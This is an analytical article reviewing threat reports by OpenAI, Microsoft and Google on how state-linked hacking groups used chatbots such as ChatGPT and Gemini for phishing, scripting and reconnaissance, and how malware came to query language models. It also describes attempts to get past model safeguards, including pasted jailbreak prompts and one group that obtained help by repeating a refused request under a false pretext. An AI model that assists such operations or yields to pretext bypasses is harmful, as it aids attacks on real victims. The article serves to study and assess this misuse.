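# What AI company threat reports show about state hackers' use of large language models

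## The first report: OpenAI and Microsoft on five state-linked groups, February 2024

A threat report is a company's public account of misuse that it found and stopped on its own products. Companies that run large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have published threat reports about hackers who use those models. Many of these hackers belong to state-linked groups, which investigators tie to a government. The security industry also calls such groups "advanced persistent threats", or APTs. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Microsoft, one of its main investors, published the first such report as a pair of blog posts on 14 February 2024. Google and Anthropic later published their own.

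Attribution is the judgement about who is behind an account or an attack. It usually starts from a cluster of activity, such as victims, malware and servers that seem to belong together. Microsoft (2023) gives a new cluster a provisional "Storm" number, and a full name only once its analysts have high confidence about who is behind it. The second word of the full name is a type of weather that stands for a country: Blizzard for Russia, Typhoon for China, Sandstorm for Iran, Sleet for North Korea. Other security firms have their own schemes, partly because each firm names what it observes itself, and firms observe different things (Sophos, *Threat Intelligence Executive Report*, 2025). So one group can have four or five names, and two firms' names can cover overlapping but not identical activity. In June 2025 Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike published a list of equivalent names,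 but Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* says the list is not an attempt to create a single standard.

In most intrusions, the attackers research the target, break in, move through the network and then copy out the data they came for. They often break in through phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to get someone to give up a password or open harmful software.

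Uplift is what an attacker can do with a model beyond what the same attacker could do without it. It can be a productivity gain, as when a group that already writes phishing emails uses a model to write them in half the time, or a new capability, as when a group that could never find unknown flaws in software starts finding them with a model's help. The two can be hard to tell apart, since a group that can suddenly send ten thousand tailored emails instead of fifty is arguably doing something new. Most of the argument about these reports is over whether models give attackers new capabilities or only make them more productive.

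### What a model provider can and cannot see

A company that runs a model on its own servers has its users' account details and prompts, and can compare the IP addresses they connect from with those of servers that investigators already link to attackers. OpenAI says in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that its investigators also use its own models to pursue leads and work out what a suspicious user is trying to do.

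Even when a provider catches an account, it sees only a small part of the operation. It doesn't see what the same people ask of other companies' models. GigaLaw's *Report Says Chinese, Russian Hackers Using ChatGPT, DeepSeek* (2025) summarises a later OpenAI finding that users linked to China and Russia combined ChatGPT with other models. A provider also can't see models that a group runs privately on its own machines, or the accounts it has failed to catch. It learns little about the victim. OpenAI may have the request for a phishing email but never find out whether anyone sent the email or clicked on it. In October, The Washington Times (2024) quoted two OpenAI investigators who wrote that they most often saw attackers use the models in one specific phase of their work.

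### How the companies found the accounts

In early 2024 Microsoft's threat intelligence team was tracking more than 300 groups, 160 of them state-linked. According to Microsoft, the team collected activity from infrastructure it had already tied to known attackers and shared it with OpenAI, which looked for misuse on its own platform. OpenAI then closed the accounts it associated with five groups. On the same day Microsoft announced that it would cut off any such group it found using its AI services and notify other providers when it saw one using theirs. Insurance Journal (2024), carrying a Reuters story, called this a blanket ban that would apply whether or not a group had broken any law or terms of service.

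In *Microsoft Is Spying on Users of Its AI Tools*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024) concluded that the companies could only know how the groups used AI by spying on chat sessions. Several of his readers objected that Microsoft might have spotted the groups by other means and only then noticed the chatbot among their tools, or that automatic filters might have flagged a cluster of odd queries from one region. Microsoft's own account supports the objectors on how the groups were first found. But a server address could not have revealed that an Iranian group wanted an email to lure prominent feminists to a fake website, so a person or program must have read the prompts, as Schneier suggested. A few months later, in Schneier on Security's *Online Privacy and Overfishing*, he and Barath Raghavan recalled that security people had found the hackers' use of AI "utterly predictable"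 and had mostly wanted to know how Microsoft knew about it.

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft gave the number of accounts or prompts, or published indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as addresses and file fingerprints) that let others check for the same attacker. Outsiders therefore have to trust the companies' matching of accounts to groups. Microsoft's use of a name like Forest Blizzard means it is confident that the group exists and works for Russia. Linking a particular ChatGPT account to that group is a separate judgement, and neither company stated in its post how confident it was in it.

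### What the five groups asked for

| Microsoft's name | Government | Other firms' names | Microsoft's categories of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russia (military intelligence) | APT28, Fancy Bear | reconnaissance, scripting |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Aquatic Panda, ControlX, RedHotel, Bronze University | reconnaissance, scripting, social engineering, operational commands |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | APT4, Maverick Panda | reconnaissance, scripting, operational commands, technical translation |
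| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran (Revolutionary Guard) | Tortoiseshell, Imperial Kitten, Yellow Liderc | scripting, social engineering, evading detection |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Kimsuky, Velvet Chollima | reconnaissance, scripting, social engineering, vulnerability research |

Forest Blizzard asked about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, which Microsoft thought might relate to conventional military operations in Ukraine. That is closer to a staff officer's homework than to hacking. The group also wanted help with basic scripts, the short programs that automate a chore such as sorting files. (It later went further and called on a language model from inside its malware.)

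Emerald Sleet's requests closely matched its usual work. In 2023 the group was posing as universities and charities to draw experts on North Korea into correspondence, and it used the model to find such experts and draft messages probably meant for them. Crimson Sandstorm also asked for phishing emails, including one that pretended to come from an international development agency. It sought help with web and app code, and with avoiding detection on a computer it had already broken into. Microsoft describes the request about avoiding detection as an attempt and does not say whether the answers helped.

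Salmon Typhoon, which has a history of targeting US defence contractors, used the model much like a search engine through 2023. The group asked about intelligence agencies, notable people, other hacking groups and common ways to hide a running program, and it had technical papers translated. The model refused when the group asked for code that looked malicious, which is the only refusal that either company reported.

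OpenAI reports that Charcoal Typhoon used its models to research companies and security tools, fix code and draft content probably meant for phishing, all of which is preparation for an attack. Microsoft adds a category for "advanced commands, deeper system access, and control", which it calls typical of an attacker who is already inside a network. This is the most interesting item in the two posts, because it alone would show a model being used in the later stages of an intrusion, but it is also one of the least detailed. Microsoft gives no example, and OpenAI's summary of the group includes nothing equivalent.

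Microsoft wanted its categories added to the public catalogues of attack techniques that MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains for defenders. For example, when Emerald Sleet asked about Follina, an already public flaw in a Windows support tool, Microsoft filed the request under "LLM-assisted vulnerability research", which sounds like a search for new flaws.

Scripting appears in all five profiles, reconnaissance in four and social engineering (manipulating people, for example by phishing) in three. Microsoft's appendix lists nine categories, but four of them, including crafting attack payloads and getting around security features, do not appear in any of the five profiles. Microsoft said the appendix also drew on "other potential misuse of AI". Reading it as a list of what the five groups did would give a much more alarming picture than the profiles do.

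### The verdict and the tests behind it

OpenAI concluded that its models offer "only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks" beyond what attackers can already achieve with "publicly available, non-AI powered tools". Microsoft called AI "another productivity tool" for attackers. It had seen no particularly novel technique and no significant attack that used the models it and OpenAI monitor closely.

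At the top of its post, OpenAI presents its conclusion about limited capabilities as something its findings show. Further down, it says more cautiously that the groups' activities are "consistent with" earlier tests of GPT-4, then its leading model, and it uses the phrase about limited capabilities to describe the result of those tests. So the conclusion comes from tests that OpenAI ran before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the five groups' activities serve as a rough check on it.

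OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes the experiments, for which OpenAI hired outside security experts to test the model on software flaws and social engineering. GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the code was short enough to fit in its input, but did poorly at building working attacks from them. It was poor at listing targets and using recent information for social engineering, but wrote realistic messages once a tester supplied background on a target. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools for reconnaissance, exploiting flaws or navigating a network, and was worse than them at finding new flaws. OpenAI thought the model might speed up some chores, such as summarising stolen data.

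This is decent evidence about new capabilities in early 2023, but poor evidence about productivity, because OpenAI's comparison leaves out time. A model might save a programmer an afternoon on a task they could have done with a search engine, and that would count as almost no gain in the comparison. "Productivity tool" is a sensible reading of the kinds of requests the groups made, but nobody tested it, and neither company measured how much time any group saved.

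OpenAI's testers saw no improvement in reconnaissance, but four of the five groups used the models for it. The groups may just have been experimenting, as Microsoft describes several of them as exploring. Or the word "reconnaissance" may cover different things. Microsoft included questions about radar and think tanks, and a chatbot that answers in the user's own language could be useful for those even if it doesn't help with scanning a network.

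### From five groups to all state hackers

Suppose OpenAI was right about the accounts it closed. It doesn't follow that language models gave state hackers little.

There is some reason to think the accounts weren't typical. Microsoft worked from servers it already knew, so it was more likely to catch operators who didn't bother to hide. It would have missed a team that connected through new infrastructure or kept its serious work off an American company's service. Microsoft called the profiles "a sample of observed activity", which it chose to illustrate techniques the industry should track. OpenAI acknowledged that it would not be able to stop every instance of misuse.

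Microsoft's statement that it found no significant attacks is some evidence that none occurred, because the company defends many networks and has information about victims that OpenAI lacks. But a phishing email carries no trace of the model that drafted it, so Microsoft could have investigated a break-in that began with one of these messages without connecting it to a chatbot.

Still, the sample provides some evidence. These were experienced groups with state backing, and they asked for help with file handling and translation. If the models of 2023 could have helped them dramatically, it would be a little surprising for none of the five to show signs of it. Outside research was consistent with this. A day after the two posts, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024), which found that models could speed up the gathering of public information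 and help novices get working code sooner. It found less evidence of meaningful new capabilities in other phases of an attack, and no sign that the models beat existing tools at finding flaws.

The posts support a narrower claim, that some operators from five groups used OpenAI's models for routine tasks and neither company saw them do anything new. Ordinary use had changed little two years later. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes AI as a "force multiplier" across the stages of an attack, while people still choose the targets and decide what to deploy. By then Microsoft had also seen early experiments with agents, which are models set up to carry out many steps with little human input, but had not yet seen them used at scale.

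### How people took it in 2024

The experts who spoke to the Associated Press were not surprised by the companies' findings, and none disputed them. Bajak (2024), in *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use*, quoted Amit Yoran, the head of the security firm Tenable, as saying, "Of course bad actors are using large-language models". Gary McGraw, a computer security veteran, criticized Microsoft, asking why it was selling defensive tools for a problem it was helping to create when it could be building more secure models. Edward Amoroso, formerly chief security officer at AT&T, said the threat might not look immediate but expected the models to become one of the most powerful offensive weapons any military has. Cybersecurity Dive reported that other analysts saw the activity as a precursor to rapid adoption by states and criminals.

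Some headlines went further than the evidence. ITPro's had state-backed hackers using generative AI "en masse" for cyberattacks, which is hard to square with five groups and no significant attacks. The Record's *OpenAI shuts down accounts linked to 5 nation-state hacking groups* kept to what had happened. Bloomberg's *Nation-State Hackers Use AI to Boost Cyber Operations* (Pashankar, 2024) called the findings the largest indication yet of state hackers' use of AI, but added that this use often came in the preliminary stages of an operation.

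On internet forums about the risks of AI, one reader welcomed the posts as tangible evidence of misuse that safety researchers had long predicted, especially phishing. The posts do confirm that state-linked groups tried this, but they give almost no evidence about whether it harmed anyone. Another reader noticed that all five groups came from countries at odds with the United States, and suspected false flags or worse, given Microsoft's ties to the American state. There is no evidence of false flags, but the sample is slanted. Microsoft names state-linked groups after types of weather, which it assigns by country. It has names for groups from South Korea and Turkey, both American allies, so it does track some friendly governments, but it has none for the United States. A third reader wondered how many of these users were really part of the state, and how many were hangers-on whom investigators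 had lumped in with it. Neither post includes enough information to tell.

Three weeks before the posts, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), with access to classified intelligence as well as industry reports, had published a forecast of how AI would affect cyberattacks. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* grades the uplift that attackers could expect over two years at each stage of an attack. The grades, in ascending order, are minimal, moderate, "uplift" and significant. Highly capable states get "uplift" in phishing and in stealing data, moderate uplift in reconnaissance and minimal uplift in moving through a network. For malware and other attack tools, the NCSC saw only a "realistic possibility" of uplift. The only "significant" grade is for phishing by novices, who start from a low base.

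Despite that last grade, the NCSC considered highly capable states "best placed" to use AI in advanced operations, because they have the money, the expertise and the data. It thought some of them might hold enough malware to train their own model to write code that slips past security filters, and no provider would see the prompts sent to such a model. It expected novices to improve most on where they started, at phishing. The grade is easy to misread. Kyle (2024), in *OpenAI and Microsoft Reveals Cyberattacks By State-Sponsored Hackers Using AI Models*, reported nearly the reverse, that a British government study had found language models to be of little benefit to advanced attackers.

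The NCSC agreed with OpenAI and Microsoft that the near-term threat would come from better versions of existing techniques. It repeated this in its May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It also judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to stay involved. Six months later, Anthropic published its first account of a largely AI-run espionage campaign.

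## OpenAI's later reports, October 2024 to 2026

OpenAI has kept publishing threat reports since February 2024, but hacking is only a small part of them. Most of the cases are scams or influence operations (covert propaganda campaigns). OpenAI's conclusion about the hacking cases hardly changed up to October 2025. It said its models gave state-linked groups nothing they could not have found elsewhere. OpenAI does not appear to have published another case of state hacking since then.

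### October 2024: one Chinese and two Iranian groups

OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) describes three hacking cases. In each, OpenAI relied on an unnamed "credible source" to identify who was behind the accounts.

In 2024 SweetSpecter, a group that researchers suspect works from China, sent phishing emails to OpenAI employees, posing as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem. OpenAI's filters kept the emails out of company inboxes. After a tip about the campaign, OpenAI found ChatGPT accounts that used the same servers as the attackers. The account holders had asked about known software flaws, ways to attack a prominent carmaker's systems, and topics that would interest government employees, presumably to use as bait.

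CyberAv3ngers, which public reporting ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, attacks the small computers that control industrial machinery. Its targets have included the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023. The group asked ChatGPT for the default passwords of industrial devices, for lists of electricity companies and routers in Jordan, and for help with scripts. It also asked a few questions about a later stage of an intrusion, such as how to extract stored passwords from a computer. OpenAI thought an attacker would once have used a search engine to find much of this information.

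The other Iranian group, STORM-0817, wanted help fixing spyware it was writing for Android phones. The spyware was unfinished, and OpenAI called it "relatively rudimentary". The group also worked on a program to collect details of people's Instagram followers, which it seems to have tested on an Iranian journalist critical of the government. It had the LinkedIn profiles of Pakistani cybersecurity specialists translated into Persian as well.

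OpenAI repeated its February phrase "limited, incremental capabilities" for both Iranian groups. It wrote that SweetSpecter did not appear to have gained anything it couldn't have got from public resources. OpenAI also said it had seen no "meaningful breakthroughs" in making new malware, and that this fitted its assessment of GPT-4o, a newer model than the one it had tested for the first report.

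This verdict is about whether the information was already public, which may have little to do with how much harm a group can do. CyberAv3ngers often got in through default or weak passwords and well-documented flaws, so it didn't need anything novel. Nobody has shown that a chatbot saved the group from searching a dozen manufacturers' manuals, but if one did, the group could attack more sites with the methods it already had, and OpenAI would still be right that it had gained no new capability.

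### February and June 2025: familiar groups and a familiar sentence

In February 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described accounts "potentially associated" with two North Korean groups. One was Emerald Sleet, whose accounts OpenAI had closed a year earlier. If the match is right, the group had returned after the ban. The users asked for help with tools for guessing remote-login passwords and with phishing aimed at cryptocurrency investors. OpenAI wrote that its models either refused or gave answers that offered no novel capability, but it did not specify which requests they refused.

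While fixing some code, one of these users pasted in web addresses that hosted malware apparently unknown to security firms. OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several firms' products now detect the malware. Hackers who debug with a chatbot show their unfinished work to the company that runs it, which puts them at a disadvantage. STORM-0817 had made the same mistake, and SC Media described that case as a group leaking its own malware code through ChatGPT.

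OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, includes a case called "Vixen and Keyhole Panda", named after two groups (also known as APT15 and APT5) that public reporting attributes to China. OpenAI linked the accounts to these groups through shared infrastructure. Some users looked for public information about US Special Operations Command, satellite ground terminals and military networks. Others wanted help with password-guessing and scanning scripts, or with everyday jobs such as configuring firewalls. One was writing code to control a fleet of Android phones that would post and like content on social media.

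Another user researched how to automate penetration testing, a mock attack that looks for weaknesses in a network. The idea was for a language model to read the results of a scan, propose the next command, receive the output and continue from there. This is the basic loop of an agent, and no other request in these cases was as forward-looking. OpenAI does not report whether the user got it to work.

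OpenAI said the investigation had given it "unusually broad visibility" into the groups' work, and that it had found no evidence of "novel capabilities or directions" beyond what public resources offer. It had used almost the same wording about SweetSpecter, and did so again in October 2025 about a Russian-speaking malware developer. Almost everything a hacker asks about is public somewhere, so OpenAI could report this finding in nearly any case.

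### October 2025: phishing Taiwan's chip industry

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes the best-documented of these cases, a cluster of accounts that overlapped with two groups security firms had already described, UNK_DROPPITCH (Proofpoint's name) and UTA0388 (Volexity's name). The operators' targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and ethnic and political groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party.

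The strongest evidence for the link is an email address that was used to register a ChatGPT account and reportedly also to send phishing messages. Some of the code the operators worked on also resembled malware that both security firms had analysed. The Chinese government's role is harder to establish. OpenAI cites the operators' use of Chinese and their choice of targets, and calls these "hallmarks consistent with" operations that serve Chinese intelligence needs. That wording would also fit a contractor. Still, outsiders can compare OpenAI's account with what two other companies published, which they could not do with the cases of February 2024.

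The operators used ChatGPT mainly for phishing and code. They wrote short, formally polite emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, posing as an academic, a conference organiser or someone in the industry. They then asked ChatGPT to change the tone, use regional vocabulary or mention a particular institution, but left implausible contact details in the signatures.

They wanted technical help with setting up publicly available scanning tools and fixing programs that let an attacker control a computer remotely. OpenAI judged them competent but unsophisticated. For example, they discussed in detail how to encrypt their traffic but used a single key that never changed.

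OpenAI mentions no specific refusal in this case. It writes in the report's summary that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests", but the concrete examples come from the Russian-speaking developer, who appears to have been a criminal. ChatGPT refused that developer's requests for a program to record keystrokes and for code to exploit a flaw. The Chinese-speaking operators may never have asked for anything so blatant. OpenAI places much of what it saw in a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent. A request for a conference invitation looks innocent, for example, so a model can refuse every openly malicious request and still be quite useful to a hacker.

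OpenAI concluded that the operators gained "incremental efficiency", which probably meant fewer language errors, faster routine coding and quicker fixes when something failed. This describes a productivity gain more specifically than the earlier reports did, though OpenAI still had no measurement of the time saved. But for a group with no fluent Japanese speaker, help writing convincing Japanese emails is close to a new capability.

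The same report describes a case with much weaker attribution. A set of Korean-language accounts sought help with malware, password theft and phishing emails, many of them about cryptocurrency. Their activity overlapped with attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions described in a report by the security firm Trellix. OpenAI said the language, themes and working hours fitted what the industry knows about North Korean hackers, but that it could not "independently make an attribution". Working hours are poor evidence here, since North and South Korea share a time zone. OpenAI also found no sign that its models had produced the malware used in those attacks. The case therefore adds little to what is known about North Korea.

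### Several models, and a partial view of each

In October 2025, OpenAI concluded from its cases that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it, and that they increasingly used more than one company's models. The operators who targeted Taiwan, for instance, used ChatGPT to research what they could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. They seemed to be exploring mass phishing, in which a program would pick targets from web pages and write a message suited to each. OpenAI could not tell whether they went ahead, or with which model.

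This makes OpenAI's estimate of uplift much less informative. Suppose the group did polish its emails in ChatGPT and then used DeepSeek to send thousands of tailored versions. OpenAI would see the polishing and report a small gain in efficiency. DeepSeek's developer might see some automation code and find it equally unremarkable. Both companies could be right that their own model added little, even though the two models together let the group run a campaign it previously lacked the staff to run.

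As with the first report, the activity OpenAI can't see probably isn't a random sample. Some users in the Vixen and Keyhole Panda case asked for help installing models such as DeepSeek on their own machines. A group that had rebuilt its whole operation around AI might well run that operation on its own machines and use ChatGPT only for minor remaining tasks. To OpenAI, the group would appear to be adding AI to its existing methods.

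Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence team, acknowledges in Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) that investigators get "just a glimpse" of how attackers use a particular model. Companies can give each other some of the missing information. A report by Anthropic allowed OpenAI to link an influence operation on Anthropic's models to people OpenAI had banned in 2024.

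### What the count of 40 networks includes

Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI "disrupted and reported over 40 networks". That figure covers every kind of misuse in its threat reports, including romance scams and fake comments about elections, so the case studies give a better idea of how much of the misuse is hacking.

| OpenAI's report | Case studies | Hacking cases | State-linked hackers among them |
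|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11 | 3 | SweetSpecter, CyberAv3ngers, STORM-0817 |
| February 2025 | 8 | 1 | Accounts possibly tied to two North Korean groups |
| June 2025 | 10 | 2 | Vixen Panda and Keyhole Panda |
| October 2025 | 7 | 3 | Accounts overlapping with UNK_DROPPITCH and UTA0388; Korean-language accounts, possibly North Korean |
| February 2026 | 7 | 0 | None |

Nine of the 36 case studies in OpenAI's reports from October 2024 to October 2025 are about hacking, and OpenAI named no government in two of them. The networks vary greatly in size, and the total includes only cases OpenAI found and chose to write up, so it can't show whether state hackers are using ChatGPT more than they used to.

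### 2026: scams, propaganda and a misleading name

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers two scams, four influence operations and one attempt to get information from American officials and analysts. The longest case concerns a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who wrote about what they called "cyber special operations". In October 2025, this user asked for a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked ChatGPT to edit a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

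The user's reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, which harassed dissidents, posted propaganda and filed false complaints to get critics banned from social media. The reports mentioned more than 100 tactics, one of which was hacking into dissidents' livestreams. "Cyber" in the name means little more than "online", and OpenAI classed the case as a covert influence operation.

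Several websites took the name literally. HEAL Security ran the headline *OpenAI Confirms that Chinese Hackers Used ChatGPT to Launch Cyberattacks*, although the article's second paragraph describes influence operations and harassment. VPN Central's *OpenAI Reveals Chinese Hackers Used ChatGPT for Cyber Operations* calls a smear campaign "covert cyberattacks". Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* describes the activity correctly. Anyone counting cases of state hacking from the first two headlines would include this one by mistake.

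OpenAI's later disruptions in 2026 did not involve state hacking either. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described Chinese propaganda about subjects such as data centres. The August cases involved a Cambodian scam network, described in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, and a fake think tank, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). In October, Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) covered two more propaganda campaigns.

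OpenAI has neither repeated nor withdrawn its verdict on state hackers since October 2025, and that verdict was about the models available then. The company has become more worried about what its newer models can do. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Security* page listed posts including *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* and *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. A finding that hackers got little from ChatGPT in 2025 is weak evidence about what they could get from the newer ones.

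### How the press treated the verdict

Most journalists, including IT Brew (2025), repeated OpenAI's "no new capability" claim with little change. Scripps News used the idea as its headline, *‘Evolution, not revolution’*. Outside experts commented extensively on the first report but are largely missing from this coverage, and Nimmo works for OpenAI. The Washington Times was more careful in 2024, noting that the scale and frequency of the misuse were not fully apparent.

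Kurko (2025), in *OpenAI Report*, presented the June 2025 cases as a warning that AI was lowering barriers for attackers. OpenAI's assessment of Vixen and Keyhole Panda neither supports nor refutes that claim. OpenAI saw no new capability, but these were established groups, and AI can lower barriers for beginners while helping experienced hackers very little. In November 2025, a month after OpenAI's last assessment of state hackers, Google wrote that attackers had moved beyond using AI only for productivity.

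## Google's reports on Gemini, January 2025 to November 2026

In January 2025, Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) concluded, much as OpenAI had, that state-linked groups were getting productivity gains from Gemini, Google's chatbot, but no new capabilities. Five more reports followed, and by November 2026 Google was announcing "the era of autonomous attacks". The hackers changed in those two years, but the reports also widened in scope. The first covered only what state-linked groups and propagandists typed into Gemini. The later ones added criminals, other companies' models and break-ins that Google's own staff had investigated, so the conclusions of 2025 and 2026 aren't fully comparable.

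### More than 20 countries, one chatbot

The Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers for the company, started with groups it already knew and matched the technical signals it uses to follow them with activity on Google's services. Its analysts then studied the prompts with help from a language model. They looked at the Gemini web application, the chat page that anyone can open. Some of the more striking cases later turned up in the API, the separate channel that software usually uses to reach a model.

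Google found state-linked groups from more than 20 countries using Gemini, and profiled the groups from four of them.

| Government | Groups using Gemini | What stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | More than 10 | The heaviest use: phishing, and research on defence experts and known software flaws |
| China | More than 20 | Help with getting deeper into a network after a break-in |
| North Korea | 9 | Research on targets, and job applications for covert IT workers |
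| Russia | 3 | Little use, most of it apparently harmless |

How many groups a country had is a poor guide to how much they used Gemini. China had more groups than Iran, but Iran's groups used it most, and one of them, APT42, accounted for over 30% of Iranian use. At least 17 countries got no profile, but the count shows that hackers working for many other governments also use chatbots, which the five groups reported in February 2024 did not show.

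Most of the requests were familiar from OpenAI and Microsoft's first report, such as fixing code, translating and looking up known flaws. The Chinese groups asked more about the later stages of an intrusion, such as how to install an email add-on silently on every computer in a network and how to find the administrators' machines. Google thought these requests resembled those of an IT administrator trying to automate routine work. Microsoft had reported similar requests from Charcoal Typhoon a year earlier, but without examples.

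One North Korean group used Gemini to draft cover letters and check average salaries. Google linked this to a scheme in which thousands of North Koreans take IT jobs under false identities and send their wages to the regime. Some North Korean research concerned organisations that the same group had already tried to hack, in campaigns that Google had stopped, which is much better evidence of intent than a prompt alone.

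Attempts to get around Gemini's safeguards were half-hearted. A few users pasted in publicly available jailbreak prompts and added a request for malware or an attack tool. Gemini refused, and one group gave up. Requests for help with attacking Gmail users or evading Google's account checks also failed. But Google was assessing its own safeguards, and refusals are easier to count than other outcomes. Gemini did help with ordinary coding, translation and research, which is mostly what these groups wanted.

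Google concluded that AI "is not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". It said AI let attackers "move faster and at higher volume" and gave skilled ones a useful framework, like Metasploit or Cobalt Strike. Security testers and criminals both use those toolkits to break into networks, and they are standard in many intrusions, so the comparison is only partly reassuring. Google did not quantify the gain in speed or volume.

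### What Russia's light use shows

One of the three Russian groups wanted help rewriting publicly available malware in another programming language and adding encryption to code. Google didn't know why it saw so little else from Russian hackers. It suggested they might be using Russian models or models on their own machines to avoid being monitored by Western platforms, or might just prefer another Western chatbot.

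All of these explanations are compatible with heavy use of AI, so the finding is weak evidence about how much Russia uses it. Google ranked countries by the Gemini users it could identify, so careful groups would rank low. The Russian group Forest Blizzard had used OpenAI's models before February 2024. Later evidence came from malware rather than chat accounts. In June 2025, Google found Forest Blizzard, which it calls APT28, using malware that gets instructions from a Chinese model. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes two programs that suspected Russian groups used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain AI-written filler to disguise what they do, and one checks the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places.

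### Malware that calls a model

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes APT28's use of this malware, which Google named PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. It was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation. PROMPTSTEAL poses as an image generation program. While the victim uses it, it sends requests through the hosting site Hugging Face to Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen generates commands that gather details of the computer and copy the victim's documents. The malware runs these commands without checking them and sends the results to the attackers.

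The technique is new, but it seems to add little capability. Any competent programmer could write those commands into the malware beforehand, and hackers were stealing documents this way long before language models. Commands that a model writes afresh may be harder for security software to recognise. But the malware depends on an outside service, which it probably reached with stolen credentials and which could block it. Google did not report how many computers PROMPTSTEAL infected, or whether the model helped it escape detection.

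Google cited PROMPTSTEAL and four other malware families when it declared a "new operational phase of AI abuse", in which attackers no longer used AI just for productivity. It tied only PROMPTSTEAL to a state and rated two of the other four as experimental. One of those two, PROMPTFLUX, is meant to have Gemini rewrite its code so that antivirus software won't recognise it. The PROMPTFLUX samples could not yet break into anything, and their file names suggested that they came from criminals.

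SiliconANGLE's headline, *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025), goes well beyond the evidence. Joyce, the head of Google's threat intelligence team, wrote more cautiously in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools* that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" such malware.

The same report's cases of state-linked groups using Gemini give the "new phase" little support. Google described most of them as similar to January's, with productivity gains rather than novel capabilities. That label seems too modest for one suspected Chinese group, which used Gemini to work its way through cloud systems it didn't know. The Iranian group MuddyWater had relied on public tools and was now researching its own custom malware with Gemini, which Google called an evolution in the group's capability. If Gemini made the difference, the group gained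 a new capability, even though plenty of other hackers already had it. (It also paid for the help. A script that it pasted into Gemini contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, and Google used them to disrupt the campaign.)

Gemini's safeguards also looked weaker than they had in January. A Chinese group got useful help from Gemini by repeating a refused request under a false pretext. The group kept using the pretext when asking about phishing and attacks on particular software. Google says it has since strengthened the model against this tactic.

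### Essential tools without a breakthrough

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) called language models "essential tools" for state-linked groups, which used them for technical research, choosing targets and writing phishing messages. It added that Google had not yet seen these groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". Both statements can be true, since a tool can be essential to routine work without providing a breakthrough. But the second sets a higher standard than Google used in January 2025, when it considered whether groups were developing novel capabilities. A group can gain a good deal that is new to it without altering the whole threat landscape.

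The February report is most useful where it connects users' activity on Gemini to their targeting of victims. One group, which Google could not attribute, used Gemini to look for particular people's email addresses and login details. Soon afterwards it sent phishing messages to all of those accounts, in a campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector. A Chinese group, Temp.HEX, used Gemini to compile information on people in Pakistan. Google did not see it attack those people, but it did see the group go after similar targets there. OpenAI rarely has such evidence of what users do outside the chatbot. Nobody knows whether either campaign would have been less successful without Gemini.

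Tom's Hardware's *Google reports that state hackers from China, Russia and Iran* emphasised that the hackers used Gemini in "all stages" of their attacks. Google had already written in January 2025 that state-linked groups used Gemini in every phase of an attack, and in the same report it said AI was not a game-changer.

### Finding flaws in software

By May 2026 Google was also drawing on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, its incident response business. That month it reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed hackers had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw the maker doesn't yet know about. This flaw was in a popular system administration tool, and it let someone with a valid password skip the second login check. The hackers were criminals, and Google did not link them to any state. They planned to use the exploit on a large scale,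 but Google warned the tool's maker and may have stopped them in time.

Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, though it didn't think the model was Gemini. The exploit script was neatly written, full of explanatory notes, and included an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a chatbot for the code. Google also argued that language models are good at noticing logic errors like this one, which conventional scanners tend to miss. That makes it plausible that a model found the flaw, although people find such errors too.

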